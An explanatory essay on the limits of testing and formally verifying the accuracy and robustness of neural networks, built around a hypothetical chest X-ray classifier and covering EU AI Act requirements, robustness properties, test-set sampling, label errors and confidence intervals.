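# Whether accuracy and robustness testing of neural networks can be complete

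## What a complete test would have to show

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a diagnosis, through many simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure sets the numbers used in those steps from examples. Engineers build such networks into cars and medical equipment, so someone has to test how well they work before they are used. Testers mainly look at accuracy and robustness. Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are right, by a stated measure, on inputs drawn from a stated population. Robustness is how far a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or conditions change in stated ways. The European Union's AI Act requires an appropriate level of both from high-risk systems, which are AI systems it regulates strictly because of their use or the product they belong to. Anyone who has to show that a network meets this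 requirement will want to know when the testing is complete, but "complete" can mean several different things.

### What a neural network computes

A hypothetical network flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It takes in a greyscale image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as a list of 1,048,576 brightness values, one per pixel, and outputs a single score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold the maker has fixed, the hospital's software moves the image to the top of the radiologist's queue.

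The network turns an image into a score through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, sums the products, adds another fixed number to each sum, and applies a simple function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The next layer repeats the procedure on these outputs with its own weights.

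Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example small enough to read. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

For 5 and 3 the three terms are 2, 3 and 0, and the output is 5. For 3 and 5 they are 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5 again. The formula always yields the larger of the two numbers. Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights:

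0.07 + 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

For 3 and 2 this network gives 3.049, for 4 and 9 it gives 9.026, and for 4 and 93 it gives 92.79. Perhaps it also returns the larger number, with a small error. That is not obvious from the weights alone, even though there are only nine of them, and networks in use can have millions.

Training produces untidy weights like these. The maker of the X-ray network collects images that doctors have labelled "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung", and starts with random weights. A program runs the network on a batch of images and measures how far the scores are from the labels. It then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce that distance, and shifts all the weights slightly in the better direction. The program repeats this with batch after batch, many thousands of times,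 without anyone writing down what a collapsed lung looks like.

This is why a tester cannot check the network line by line against a specification. In a payroll program, a rule that overtime earns one and a half times the normal wage has a matching line of code, and a reviewer can compare the two. A neural network's code consists of multiplications and additions that would look much the same if the network sorted photographs of animals, and everything specific to lungs is in the weights. There is also no written rule to compare the code with. Bollig points out that specifying a correct animal classifier would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore". Narrower requirements are easier to write down, for instance that a small change to an image must not change the classification. A precise statement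 of this kind about inputs and outputs, which a network either satisfies or violates, is called a property.

### Four meanings of "complete"

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky, 1982) lists what this requires: a program that runs, a description of the inputs it should handle, a description of the expected behaviour, a way to observe the actual behaviour, and a way to decide whether the two agree. The expected behaviour is often the hardest to obtain. Ideally a tester would have an "oracle", a source that supplies the right output for any input. For the invented X-ray network, the nearest thing to an oracle is a panel of radiologists, perhaps with a CT scan of the same patient. Getting answers this way is slow and expensive, and the answers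 are occasionally wrong.

For neural networks, verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in some region, without running the network on each one. Older writers on software often count testing as a form of verification. A test campaign could be called "complete" for at least four different achievements.

| What "complete" means | The question it answers | For the invented X-ray network |
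|---|---|---|
| Every input tried (an exhaustive test) | Is the output right for each possible input? | Run all possible images and check every flag |
| A stated property proved for a whole region | Does any input in this region violate the property? | Prove that shifting each pixel of one X-ray by at most one grey level never changes the flag |
| A failure rate bounded with stated confidence | How often will the system fail on inputs drawn like the test inputs? | Draw labelled X-rays at random and calculate how high the error rate could still be |
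| Every item on a regulator's list carried out | Has the maker done what the rules ask for? | Go through the required tests and documents one by one |

Success in one row does not imply success in another. If the X-ray network never flagged anything, it would satisfy the property in the second row around every image, because its output would never change. It would also be right 99 per cent of the time if one X-ray in a hundred showed a collapsed lung, but it would miss every one of those cases.

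The third row concerns probability. If a tester draws 300 images at random and the network gets them all right, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, because a network with a 1 per cent error rate would get all 300 right only about 5 per cent of the time. This bound applies only to images from the same source as the 300, and it doesn't identify which images the network will get wrong.

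Software engineers have long used rules that let them stop testing once they have covered everything on a list, such as every statement in the program. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) treats such a rule as a function that takes a program, a specification and a set of tests and returns "adequate" or "not adequate". It surveys two decades of research and concludes that the exact relationship between any particular rule and the correctness of the software that passes "remains unclear". A finished list is still useful because outsiders can check it, but how much it shows about the network depends on what is on it.

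Bollig's second network is a small example of how a proof differs from a handful of tests. His three sample outputs all lie within about 0.2 of the larger number, but the error can also be bounded for every pair of inputs between 0 and 10. Each ReLU either passes its number on or returns zero. For any one combination of these, the formula is a weighted sum, which takes its highest and lowest values at the corners of the area where that combination applies. Checking those few corners proves that the output is always within 0.86 of the larger number, for all of the infinitely many pairs in the range. The worst pair is 10 and 0, where the network returns 10.85. The proof does not cover inputs outside the range. For 0 and −10 the network returns 10.06, although the larger number is 0. The three samples could not have revealed this error because none of them contained a negative number.

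Computer scientists also apply "complete" to the tools that search for such proofs, and this fifth use causes confusion. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a property holds for every input in a region. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, so a verifier that always answers "don't know" is sound but useless. A complete verifier is a sound verifier that, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds an input that violates it, called a counterexample. Because "complete" here describes the tool rather than its coverage, a complete verifier may have settled only one small property around one X-ray and left the rest of the network's behaviour open.

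### Why nobody can try every input

Adrion and colleagues write that exhaustive testing is the only method based on running a program that guarantees the program is correct, but they call it impractical because the set of possible inputs is usually infinite or far too large. For images, one can calculate the size of that set.

A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Each pixel can take any of 256 levels of brightness, independently of the others, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1,888. A computer that tried a billion billion images per second would need more than 10^1,862 years to try them all. For the invented X-ray network, with its million pixels, the number of possible images is about 2.5 million digits long.

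Nearly all of these images are meaningless speckle, and no oracle can determine whether random noise shows a collapsed lung. Testing only realistic images would not solve the problem, because no one has a rule that separates realistic X-rays from the rest, and there are still too many realistic ones to test. If each pixel in a single 28 by 28 picture with no pure black or pure white in it can stay as it is, go up one level or go down one level, there are 3 to the power 784 possible pictures, about 10 to the power 374, which a person could hardly tell apart.

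The arithmetic rules out exhaustive tests for images, but not for everything. Hillel Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that one can prove a function with a finite set of inputs correct by trying them all. A network that takes eight yes-or-no answers has only 256 possible inputs, which a tester can get through in an afternoon. The proposal for ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, an international technical standard, adds another obstacle for larger systems: their range of use is often open, so nobody can define the full set of inputs.

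### What the theory of software testing had already established

Programmers met the same difficulty long before neural networks became common. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2 to the power 54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He found sampling inadequate too, because a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that a programmer can use tests "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

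People usually quote Dijkstra's remark without its condition, which is that the tester treats the mechanism as a black box and looks only at what goes in and what comes out. His remedy was to use the mechanism's internal structure, so that a few tests plus some reasoning cover the remaining cases. Faster hardware has since made the exhaustive test in his example feasible. A processor that performs a billion multiplications per second would run every case in about seven months, and a thousand of them would need five hours. No comparable gain in speed would make it feasible to test 10 to the power 1,888 cases.

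Could a well-chosen sample do the work of an exhaustive test? Goodenough and Gerhart, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), proved that it could, under conditions. They looked at the rule by which a tester selects test sets, which they called a criterion. In the notation of Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, D is the set of all inputs, OK(d) means that the program handles input d correctly, and a test set T succeeds if OK(t) holds for every t in T. Two definitions follow:

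- A criterion is reliable if all the test sets it allows agree: either every one of them succeeds or every one fails.
- A criterion is valid if, whenever the program mishandles some input, the criterion allows at least one test set that fails.

A criterion that is both reliable and valid is ideal, and a single successful test set then proves the program correct. Suppose a permitted test set succeeds although the program contains an error. Validity implies that some other permitted test set fails. Reliability implies that the first must then fail too, which contradicts the assumption that it succeeds.

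It is easy to make a criterion either valid or reliable, but hard to make it both. "Test with any one X-ray you like" is valid, because any image that the network gets wrong is a permitted test, but it is unreliable, because one tester may pick a bad image and another a good one. "Test with this particular X-ray" is reliable, because there is only one possible test set, but it will miss nearly every error. Zhu and colleagues cite a later finding by Weyuker and Ostrand that every criterion has at least one of the two features for any given program. Showing that a criterion has both amounts to a proof about the program. Bougé therefore describes testing with an ideal criterion as a special case of proving, because the test results are conclusive only after someone has proved that the criterion is ideal.

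In 1976 William Howden showed, as Adrion and colleagues report, that no algorithm can find ideal test criteria for programs in general. A standard kind of argument explains why. Suppose a procedure could produce, for any program and specification, a finite test set whose success guaranteed correctness. For any program M, we can write a program Q that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. If Q is specified to always output 0, it is correct exactly when M never stops. The procedure would supply a finite list of values of n, and running Q on them would reveal whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs, so the supposed one cannot exist. The result does not rule out finding a suitable test set for a particular program. One always exists (for a faulty program, one failing input is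 enough), but no general method finds it.

Later work therefore narrowed the class of programs. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* covers only control structures that a finite-state machine can represent. A technical report from Virginia, *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), proves that finitely many test inputs can establish that two programs are equivalent, provided both belong to a known finite set of programs.

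### What carries over to neural networks

Dijkstra's black-box argument applies fully to neural networks. One misread X-ray proves that a network makes errors, but a thousand correct readings prove nothing about the next X-ray unless the tester assumes something about where it comes from. Only part of his remedy applies. The maker can inspect every weight in the network, and verifiers rely on this access. But Dijkstra also wanted programmers to give their programs a structure that people can reason about, and training produces no such structure.

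Howden's obstacle mostly does not apply to the simplest networks. His result depends on programs that may run for ever, but a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always stops after a fixed number of steps. If such a network uses ReLU layers and the property being tested can be written as linear inequalities, a procedure exists that can always determine whether the property holds, though it may take impossibly long. For some networks with internal memory, no such procedure exists.

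The assumption that makes sampling reasonable for ordinary software does not carry over to neural networks. Testers divide the inputs into groups that the program handles alike and try one or two from each group. They assume that if the program handles one input in a group correctly, it handles them all correctly, which Bougé calls a uniformity hypothesis. This is plausible for a payroll program, because everyone with overtime goes through the same line of code. In the X-ray network, every image goes through the same multiplications, so the code provides no basis for dividing images into groups, and grouping them by how similar they look is unsafe. According to the ISO/IEC proposal, very small, specific changes to an input can drastically alter a network's output, and its performance on some inputs may not represent its performance on others.

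The Virginia result about finite sets of programs can't be applied here for a different reason. Networks with a fixed layout and 32-bit weights do form a finite, though enormous, set. But to use the theorem, a tester would need a second program that reads every X-ray correctly, and would need to know that this program belongs to the same set. Nobody has such a program. The whole theory also assumes that the predicate OK(d) is defined, but when competent radiologists disagree about an X-ray, it is undefined until someone decides whose reading counts.

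## Stating what the network must do and under which conditions

Before anyone can call a test complete, someone has to write down several choices, including whose reading of an X-ray counts. Suppose a network flags all 300 collapsed lungs in one hospital's X-ray archive. Whether this test is complete depends on what the network's maker promised. If the maker promised that it would flag every collapsed lung in that archive, the test is exhaustive. If the maker promised that it would flag at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs among similar patients, the 300 successes strongly support the promise, provided the archive is a fair sample. If the maker promised that it would flag every collapsed lung anywhere, the 300 images cannot establish this because they don't include patients outside the archive.

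### What a robustness claim has to contain

The EU AI Act's article on robustness sets a goal but no measure or threshold. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that no general definition can fill this gap. They cite an international technical report that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite test could confirm. In their account, a usable requirement names the aspect of performance that must stay stable ("robustness of what"), the changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"), the environment it works in, and the largest tolerable drop in performance. The right choices depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

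Their argument is conceptual, and they illustrate it by comparing two published studies on medical images. One group of researchers tested a network that detects kidney cancer on tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. Another group trained a network to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Both reported how well their network separated sick from healthy patients before and after the images changed, but neither test could replace the other. The comparison shows that researchers choose different tests for similar systems. It doesn't show that either group chose well, since someone could also tamper with a chest X-ray.

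Tamponi and colleagues want standards bodies to agree on common terms, then draw up an exhaustive list of relevant changes for each field, with their causes and remedies. A shared repository of tests would keep the guidance up to date. They concede that identifying every possible risk is unrealistic, so an "exhaustive" list can only cover what experts have thought of so far.

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say that a robustness claim identifies a system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions under which it must do so, and the result that counts as acceptable. For example, a claim might be that a classifier keeps a minimum accuracy when noise of a stated strength affects its images. Evidence about noise would not support a claim about fog or blur. They add that the scope of an audit should state the system's boundary,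 the kinds of failure under study and the assumptions, and justify whatever it leaves out.

These items come from a list of 44 things that a robustness audit should cover. Owotogbe and colleagues searched 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 items, which 128 practitioners then rated. The practitioners agreed in 81 per cent of the 5,504 ratings. The researchers added the 44th item after two respondents pointed out that the list ignored parts bought from other companies. The agreement is weak evidence that the list is right, because about four in five respondents had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness, and few people would disagree that an audit should define its scope. Nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit, but it is still a useful checklist for writing a requirement.

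### Use, operating conditions and unacceptable errors

The intended use comes first because it determines how much harm an error can do. If the X-ray network only reorders a queue and a radiologist reads every image, a missed collapse causes a delay. If radiologists read only the images the network flags, the same miss could leave the patient untreated. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore ask for a description of the task, the users, the degree of automation and the unsuitable uses.

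Operating conditions are the stated range of inputs, users and surroundings for which a system is meant to work. To write them, the maker lists everything that can vary between X-rays: the patient's age, whether the patient stands or lies down, the direction of the beam, the scanner, and the software that processes the image. For each, the maker states a permitted range and a way to detect images outside it. The hospital's software can read a patient's age from the record and withhold a child's X-ray from the network. But it has no record of whether the patient moved during the exposure, so it could not enforce a condition that patients stay still. Each exclusion makes the claim about the remaining X-rays easier to test but leaves more patients without the network's help.

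The maker then has to decide which errors are unacceptable. Most verification tools sort results into safe and unsafe, but Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, rank errors by severity. In their example, it is acceptable for a robot to mistake a "yield" sign for a "stop" sign, because both mean it should be careful, but not to mistake either for a speed limit. They acknowledge that the ranking depends on the analyst's judgement. The X-ray network has only two outputs, so its maker would have to rank errors by the patient's condition, treating a missed large collapse as worse than a missed small one.

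### Local robustness and the choice of distance

Some requirements can take the form of a mathematical property. Researchers most often use local robustness, which concerns one image x and all images x′ close to it:

for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x′)) = class(f(x))

Here f is the network, class(f(x)) is its decision (flag or no flag), ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between images x and x′, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance that the property covers. All the images x′ within that distance of x form the perturbation set. The formula does not include the correct decision for x, so a network that misclassifies x can still be robust at x.

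Researchers measure distance in several ways. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), like other verification research, uses the largest change to any single pixel. *FocusBranch* (2026) counts the pixels that change, regardless of how much each one changes. Another common measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel.

An invented example shows how all of these can mislead. On an X-ray, a small lung collapse may appear only as a faint line where the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall. Suppose the line covers 3,000 pixels and differs from its surroundings by 10 grey levels. Erasing it would make the collapse impossible for any radiologist to see. Brightening the whole original image by 20 grey levels, as a different exposure might, would leave the collapse as visible as before.

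| | Erasing the line | Brightening the image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one pixel | 10 grey levels | 20 grey levels |
| Number of pixels changed | 3,000 | 1,048,576 |
| Square root of the summed squares | about 548 | 20,480 |
| Right answer | changes | stays the same |

By every measure, the harmless change in exposure is larger than the removal of the line. If the maker sets ε at 20 grey levels per pixel to cover the brighter image, the perturbation set also contains the image without the line. A network that flags the original and satisfies the property must then flag that image too. An ε of 9 grey levels avoids this, but the property no longer covers the brighter image.

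Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated the problem on networks that read handwritten digits. Changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They also examined a network that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87 per cent of test images, to give the right digit even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. They altered images by hand within that limit to make people see a different digit. The network agreed with people on only 12 per cent of the altered images, because its guarantee required it to keep its original answer even when the right answer had changed. A limit of 0.4 is about 100 grey levels, far more than anyone would choose for X-rays. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no other image task had networks with such strong robustness.

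A better distance measure would always place images with the same correct answer closer together than images with different answers. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the original task. With it, a classifier could label every new X-ray correctly using only two examples, one that shows a collapsed lung and one that doesn't, by giving the new X-ray the same label as the nearer example.

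Researchers often set ε by convention, commonly at 8/255, or eight grey levels, for photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) mainly uses 4/255, and reports that networks trained to withstand 8/255 did slightly worse on ordinary test images. The maker of the X-ray network could instead derive ε from measurements. Repeated X-rays of the same test object would show how much noise the scanner adds, and ε should be at least that large. Radiologists could then identify the smallest change that removes a visible collapse, and ε should stay below it.

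### Why the same property cannot hold everywhere

Local robustness covers the surroundings of one X-ray, and the next patient's X-ray will almost certainly lie outside them. Global robustness, which Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, extends the property to all images:

for every x and every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x′)) = class(f(x))

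If we take this property literally, only a useless network can satisfy it, one that gives every image the same answer. Otherwise, any X-ray that the network flags can be turned into one that it doesn't flag in at most 255 steps, changing each pixel by at most one grey level per step. At some step the flag disappears, and the images just before and after that step violate the property for any ε of one grey level or more. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a way to avoid this problem, which is to allow a strip between the classes where either answer is acceptable, but adds that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network with such strips.

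Athavale and colleagues propose a weaker version, which requires the network to give two nearby images the same class only if its confidence on one of them exceeds a threshold. Confidence is the network's highest output score, which may differ from its actual chance of being right. Borderline cases no longer count as violations, but a network that is never confident passes automatically, so the requirement must also state how often the network has to be confident and right.

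A higher threshold also makes the property easier to prove because it excludes more inputs. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), a proof for a small network for aircraft collision avoidance took 182 seconds with a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds with 0.7. With 0.6, the program ran out of time.

A successful proof may cover many inputs that don't matter to any hospital. For example, the property in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) applies to every possible input, including meaningless noise. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds that researchers have not agreed on a definition of global robustness, so a requirement should give the property's formula as well as its name.

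### Rotation, blur and a new scanner

Rotating an X-ray by three degrees changes many pixels, often by a lot, but does not change the diagnosis, so a limit on pixel changes is unsuitable for rotations. The maker can instead limit the angle and require the same decision for every rotation of x between −5 and 5 degrees. The perturbation set then contains only rotated copies of x, and a verifier can search it if someone also specifies how the software fills in pixels after a rotation.

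Such properties can be very sensitive to the limit chosen. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an attempt to prove that slanting an image would not change a network's answer. The proof succeeded for 76 of 100 images with a slant of up to 0.1, but for only 4 with a slant of up to 0.2. Each attempt was allowed 20 minutes, so some of the other images may also have been safe.

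For blur or brightness, people can help set the limit. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) had about 2,000 people recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, including blur, noise and artificial frost. They scored each alteration from 0 for no visible loss of quality towards 1 for severe loss, and estimated how far it could go before people's performance suffered. For frost the limit was 0.84, and up to that point they require a network to be as accurate on frosted images as on the originals. A second requirement, with a limit of 0.91, compares the network's answers before and after the change, so one can check it without knowing the right answers. Both requirements concern rates over many images, so one checks them by testing. The limits apply to people recognising cars, so the maker of the X-ray network would have to repeat the experiment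 with radiologists.

A new scanner is harder to specify because it may change sharpness, noise, contrast and image processing at once, and no single number, such as an angle, describes the difference. The maker needs real X-rays from the new scanner, and the results will apply only to that scanner model and its settings.

### Properties that nobody can write as a formula

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) distinguishes properties based on distance, properties that must hold for all inputs, and properties based on what the inputs mean. Engineers can write the last kind when each input is a meaningful quantity, such as the distance to another aircraft in a collision-avoidance network. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes a medical example, a drug-dosing network whose developers could state its properties directly in clinical units.

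The X-ray network takes a million brightness values as input, and no range of values for any pixel means "collapsed lung". The maker therefore cannot write the property "flags every collapsed lung" as a formula, and the same problem arises with Bollig's animal classifier. Anyone who could write such a formula would no longer need the network. The maker also has no formula for limiting the property to realistic X-rays. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training images.

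This may help to explain why, as *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes, verification research has concentrated on local robustness. Writing the formula requires no knowledge of lungs, but translating it for a verifier takes care. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues with fewer than 800 pixels, the one-line formula becomes a couple of thousand lines in the standard file format. A mistake in those lines could lead the verifier to prove the wrong property.

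### A written requirement for the X-ray network

The maker of the invented network could begin its requirement as follows:

- Use: the network moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the queue, and a radiologist still reads every X-ray.
- Operating conditions: the patient is at least 18 years old and stands upright, the beam passes from back to front, and the scanner is one of four listed models.
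- Exclusions: the software leaves all other X-rays in the normal queue.
- Right answer: two radiologists read each test image independently, and a third decides if they disagree.
- Unacceptable error: the network misses a collapse that leaves a gap of more than 2 cm between lung and chest wall.

The maker then adds clauses that somebody has to check. In the table, a clause counts as settled by a test if a finite number of runs can confirm it, at least with stated confidence. The first clause uses sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs that the network flags.

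| Clause | Can a test settle it? | Can a proof settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity is at least 95 per cent, and the network flags at most 10 per cent of X-rays without a collapsed lung | Yes, with stated confidence, on a random sample | No |
| The network makes no unacceptable error on the test set | Yes, by running every image | Not needed |
| Noise: for each of 200 named X-rays, changing every pixel by up to 2 grey levels never changes the flag | No, a test can only find violations | Yes, in principle, one X-ray at a time |
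| Position: turning each X-ray by a random angle of up to 5 degrees lowers sensitivity by at most 2 percentage points | Yes, with stated confidence | No |
| Scanner: no patient's flag would change if another listed scanner took the X-ray | No | No |

The limit on false alarms is necessary because a network that flagged every X-ray would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent. A proof cannot establish whether the network meets the clauses about sensitivity, because they concern future patients and no formula describes those patients' X-rays. The noise clause avoids this difficulty because it applies only to 200 specified images.

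A hospital would want the scanner clause to hold, but nobody can establish that it does. The maker could ask a few volunteers to be X-rayed on two scanners, which would expose them to extra radiation, but a few pairs of images cannot show that no patient's flag would ever change. No formula can calculate what the other scanner would have recorded. The maker can replace the clause with a testable one that requires sensitivity to reach 95 per cent on each of the four scanners. This is a weaker promise, because the network could meet it and still miss patients on one scanner whom it would have flagged on another.

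## Measuring accuracy on a test set

The maker of the hypothetical X-ray network has promised that it will flag at least 95 per cent of X-rays showing a collapsed lung and at most 10 per cent of the others. To check this, the maker needs a test set of X-rays that were not used in training and that radiologists have labelled with the right answers. Counting the errors takes minutes, but other decisions can change whether the network passes. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) list four in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*: which measure to use, how to balance several measures, which data to measure on, and which result is good enough. They argue that none of these is purely technical, because each determines which errors the maker tolerates and who suffers from them.

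### Choosing the measure

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays, and 100 of them show a collapsed lung. The network flags 97 of the 100, but also 792 of the other 9,900. The table compares the network with the earlier program that never flags anything.

| Measure | X-ray network | Program that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that are right | 92% | 99% |
| Sensitivity: share of collapsed lungs flagged | 97% | 0% |
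| Specificity: share of other X-rays left unflagged | 92% | 100% |
| Precision: share of flags that are right | 11% | none, as there are no flags |

The useless program scores best on the share of right answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise the same doubt about an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent in detecting melanoma, a skin cancer that is very rare in the general population. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because each is calculated from only one group of patients, the sick or the healthy, so right answers about the healthy majority cannot offset missed cases.

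With two measures, someone must still decide how many extra false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. If the maker lowers the score at which the network flags an image, the network might catch 99 of the 100 collapses but also flag 1,980 healthy patients. That is two fewer misses and 1,188 more false alarms, which is an improvement only if one miss does more harm than 594 false alarms. The maker's limit of 10 per cent on false alarms already implies a choice, since it rules out the lower setting however harmful a miss may be. Combined scores, such as the F1 score (an average of precision and sensitivity that is weighted towards the lower of the two), hide this choice in a formula. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see advantages in reporting the measures separately, although the maker must then set a pass mark for each.

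If the hospital shows doctors the score itself, calibration matters too. When a network is calibrated, about 80 per cent of the X-rays that score about 0.8 show a collapse. A tester can check this by grouping the X-rays by score and counting the collapses in each group. Poor calibration does no harm if the software only compares the score with a fixed cut-off, but it could badly mislead a doctor who reads 0.8 as a probability.

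### Drawing the sample

At one collapse per 100 X-rays, the maker would need about 40,000 random X-rays to find 400 collapses. The maker can test on fewer X-rays by drawing two random samples, 400 with a collapse and 2,000 without, and measuring sensitivity on the first and specificity on the second. However, the combined samples would give misleading figures for precision and calibration, because collapses are more common in them than in the hospital. With 388 correct flags and 160 false ones, the network's precision would be 71 per cent on the test set but only 11 per cent in the hospital.

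The maker also has to decide where the 400 collapses come from. Searching old reports for the words "collapsed lung" is quick, but it leaves out every collapse that the hospital's radiologists overlooked. Those are probably the hardest cases, and without them the measured sensitivity will be too high.

Several images of one patient cause a different problem. If some are in the training data and others in the test set, the network may do well by recognizing features of that patient. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest putting all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test set, which better estimates performance on new patients. Even then, 400 images of 200 patients contain less information than one image each of 400 patients, because a network that misses a collapse in one image will often miss it in another image of the same patient.

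Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of men and women, or of sick and healthy patients, the same in the training and test data. Balancing many characteristics at once is difficult. A test set may contain the right share of women and of patients over 80 but hardly any women over 80. No sampling method protects against distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it meets in use.

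### Labelling the images

Wrong labels can make a good network look bad. If 12 of the 400 X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" in fact show healthy lungs, a network that reads every image correctly will appear to miss 12 collapses. The effect is much larger when the condition is rare and the maker labels a plain random sample. If radiologists wrongly mark 1 per cent of the 9,900 healthy X-rays as collapsed, there are 99 false collapses beside the 100 real ones, and the network's measured sensitivity falls from 97 to about 53 per cent.

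Label errors can also raise the network's score. If the radiologists and the network miss the same faint collapse, the network's wrong answer counts as correct. A maker who rechecks only the images on which the network and the label disagree will correct the errors that lower the score but miss those that raise it, so the recheck should also include a random sample of the images on which they agree.

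Label errors are common in well-known test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for them in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A program picked out suspicious labels and people checked them. The researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong, and at least 6 per cent in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Errors on that scale would make the test result meaningless for a requirement that allows 5 per cent of misses.

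### Setting the pass mark beforehand

The AI Act sets no minimum figure for accuracy or robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote the Commission's request for technical standards, which describes accuracy in the Act's sense as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, rather than its share of right answers. The maker has to name the measures, justify them and report the expected accuracy, including for relevant groups of people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming European standard to regulate this procedure but leave the maker, and ultimately the authorities, to decide what level of accuracy is sufficient.

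An obvious way to set the required accuracy is to compare the network with people, but should it match an average radiologist or the best one? In the skin-cancer example, a system that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than dermatologists, while one that supports family doctors could be acceptable with lower accuracy. By the same reasoning, the X-ray network's required accuracy can be lower because it only reorders a queue.

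The maker should write down the pass mark, the score cut-off and the method of calculation before opening the test set. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever ones let the network pass.

### Calculating the interval

The network misses 12 of the 400 collapses, so its measured sensitivity is 97.0 per cent. Another 400 patients would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how far the true sensitivity could plausibly be from the measured one. If the test were repeated 100 times with new patients, about 95 of the resulting 95 per cent confidence intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

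The Wilson interval, which works well for shares close to 0 or 100 per cent, contains every possible sensitivity p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p̂ is the measured share and n is the number of cases. The square root is the typical chance variation in a sample of n cases if the true value is p, and 1.96 is the multiple that chance exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. For p = 0.95 and n = 400, the right-hand side is 0.0214. The measured value is only 0.02 away from 0.95, so 95 per cent stays in the interval. The whole interval runs from about 94.8 to 98.3 per cent. Since values below 95 per cent remain plausible, the test does not establish the promised sensitivity. The false alarms pass: 160 in 2,000 is 8 per cent, with an interval from 6.9 to 9.3.

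Other methods give a different verdict on the same 12 misses.

| Method | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Shows 95%? |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson interval, two-sided | 94.8% | No |
| Simple textbook interval, two-sided | 95.3% | Yes |
| Wilson bound, one-sided | 95.3% | Yes |

The simple interval uses the variation expected at the measured accuracy of 97 per cent rather than at each candidate value for the true accuracy. This makes it too narrow near 100 per cent, and after a perfect score it shrinks to a single point. Bootstrapping, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call the most common approach in machine learning, also gives a single point after a perfect score. It draws many new samples from the test set, and if the network made no errors on the test set, no sample will contain any.

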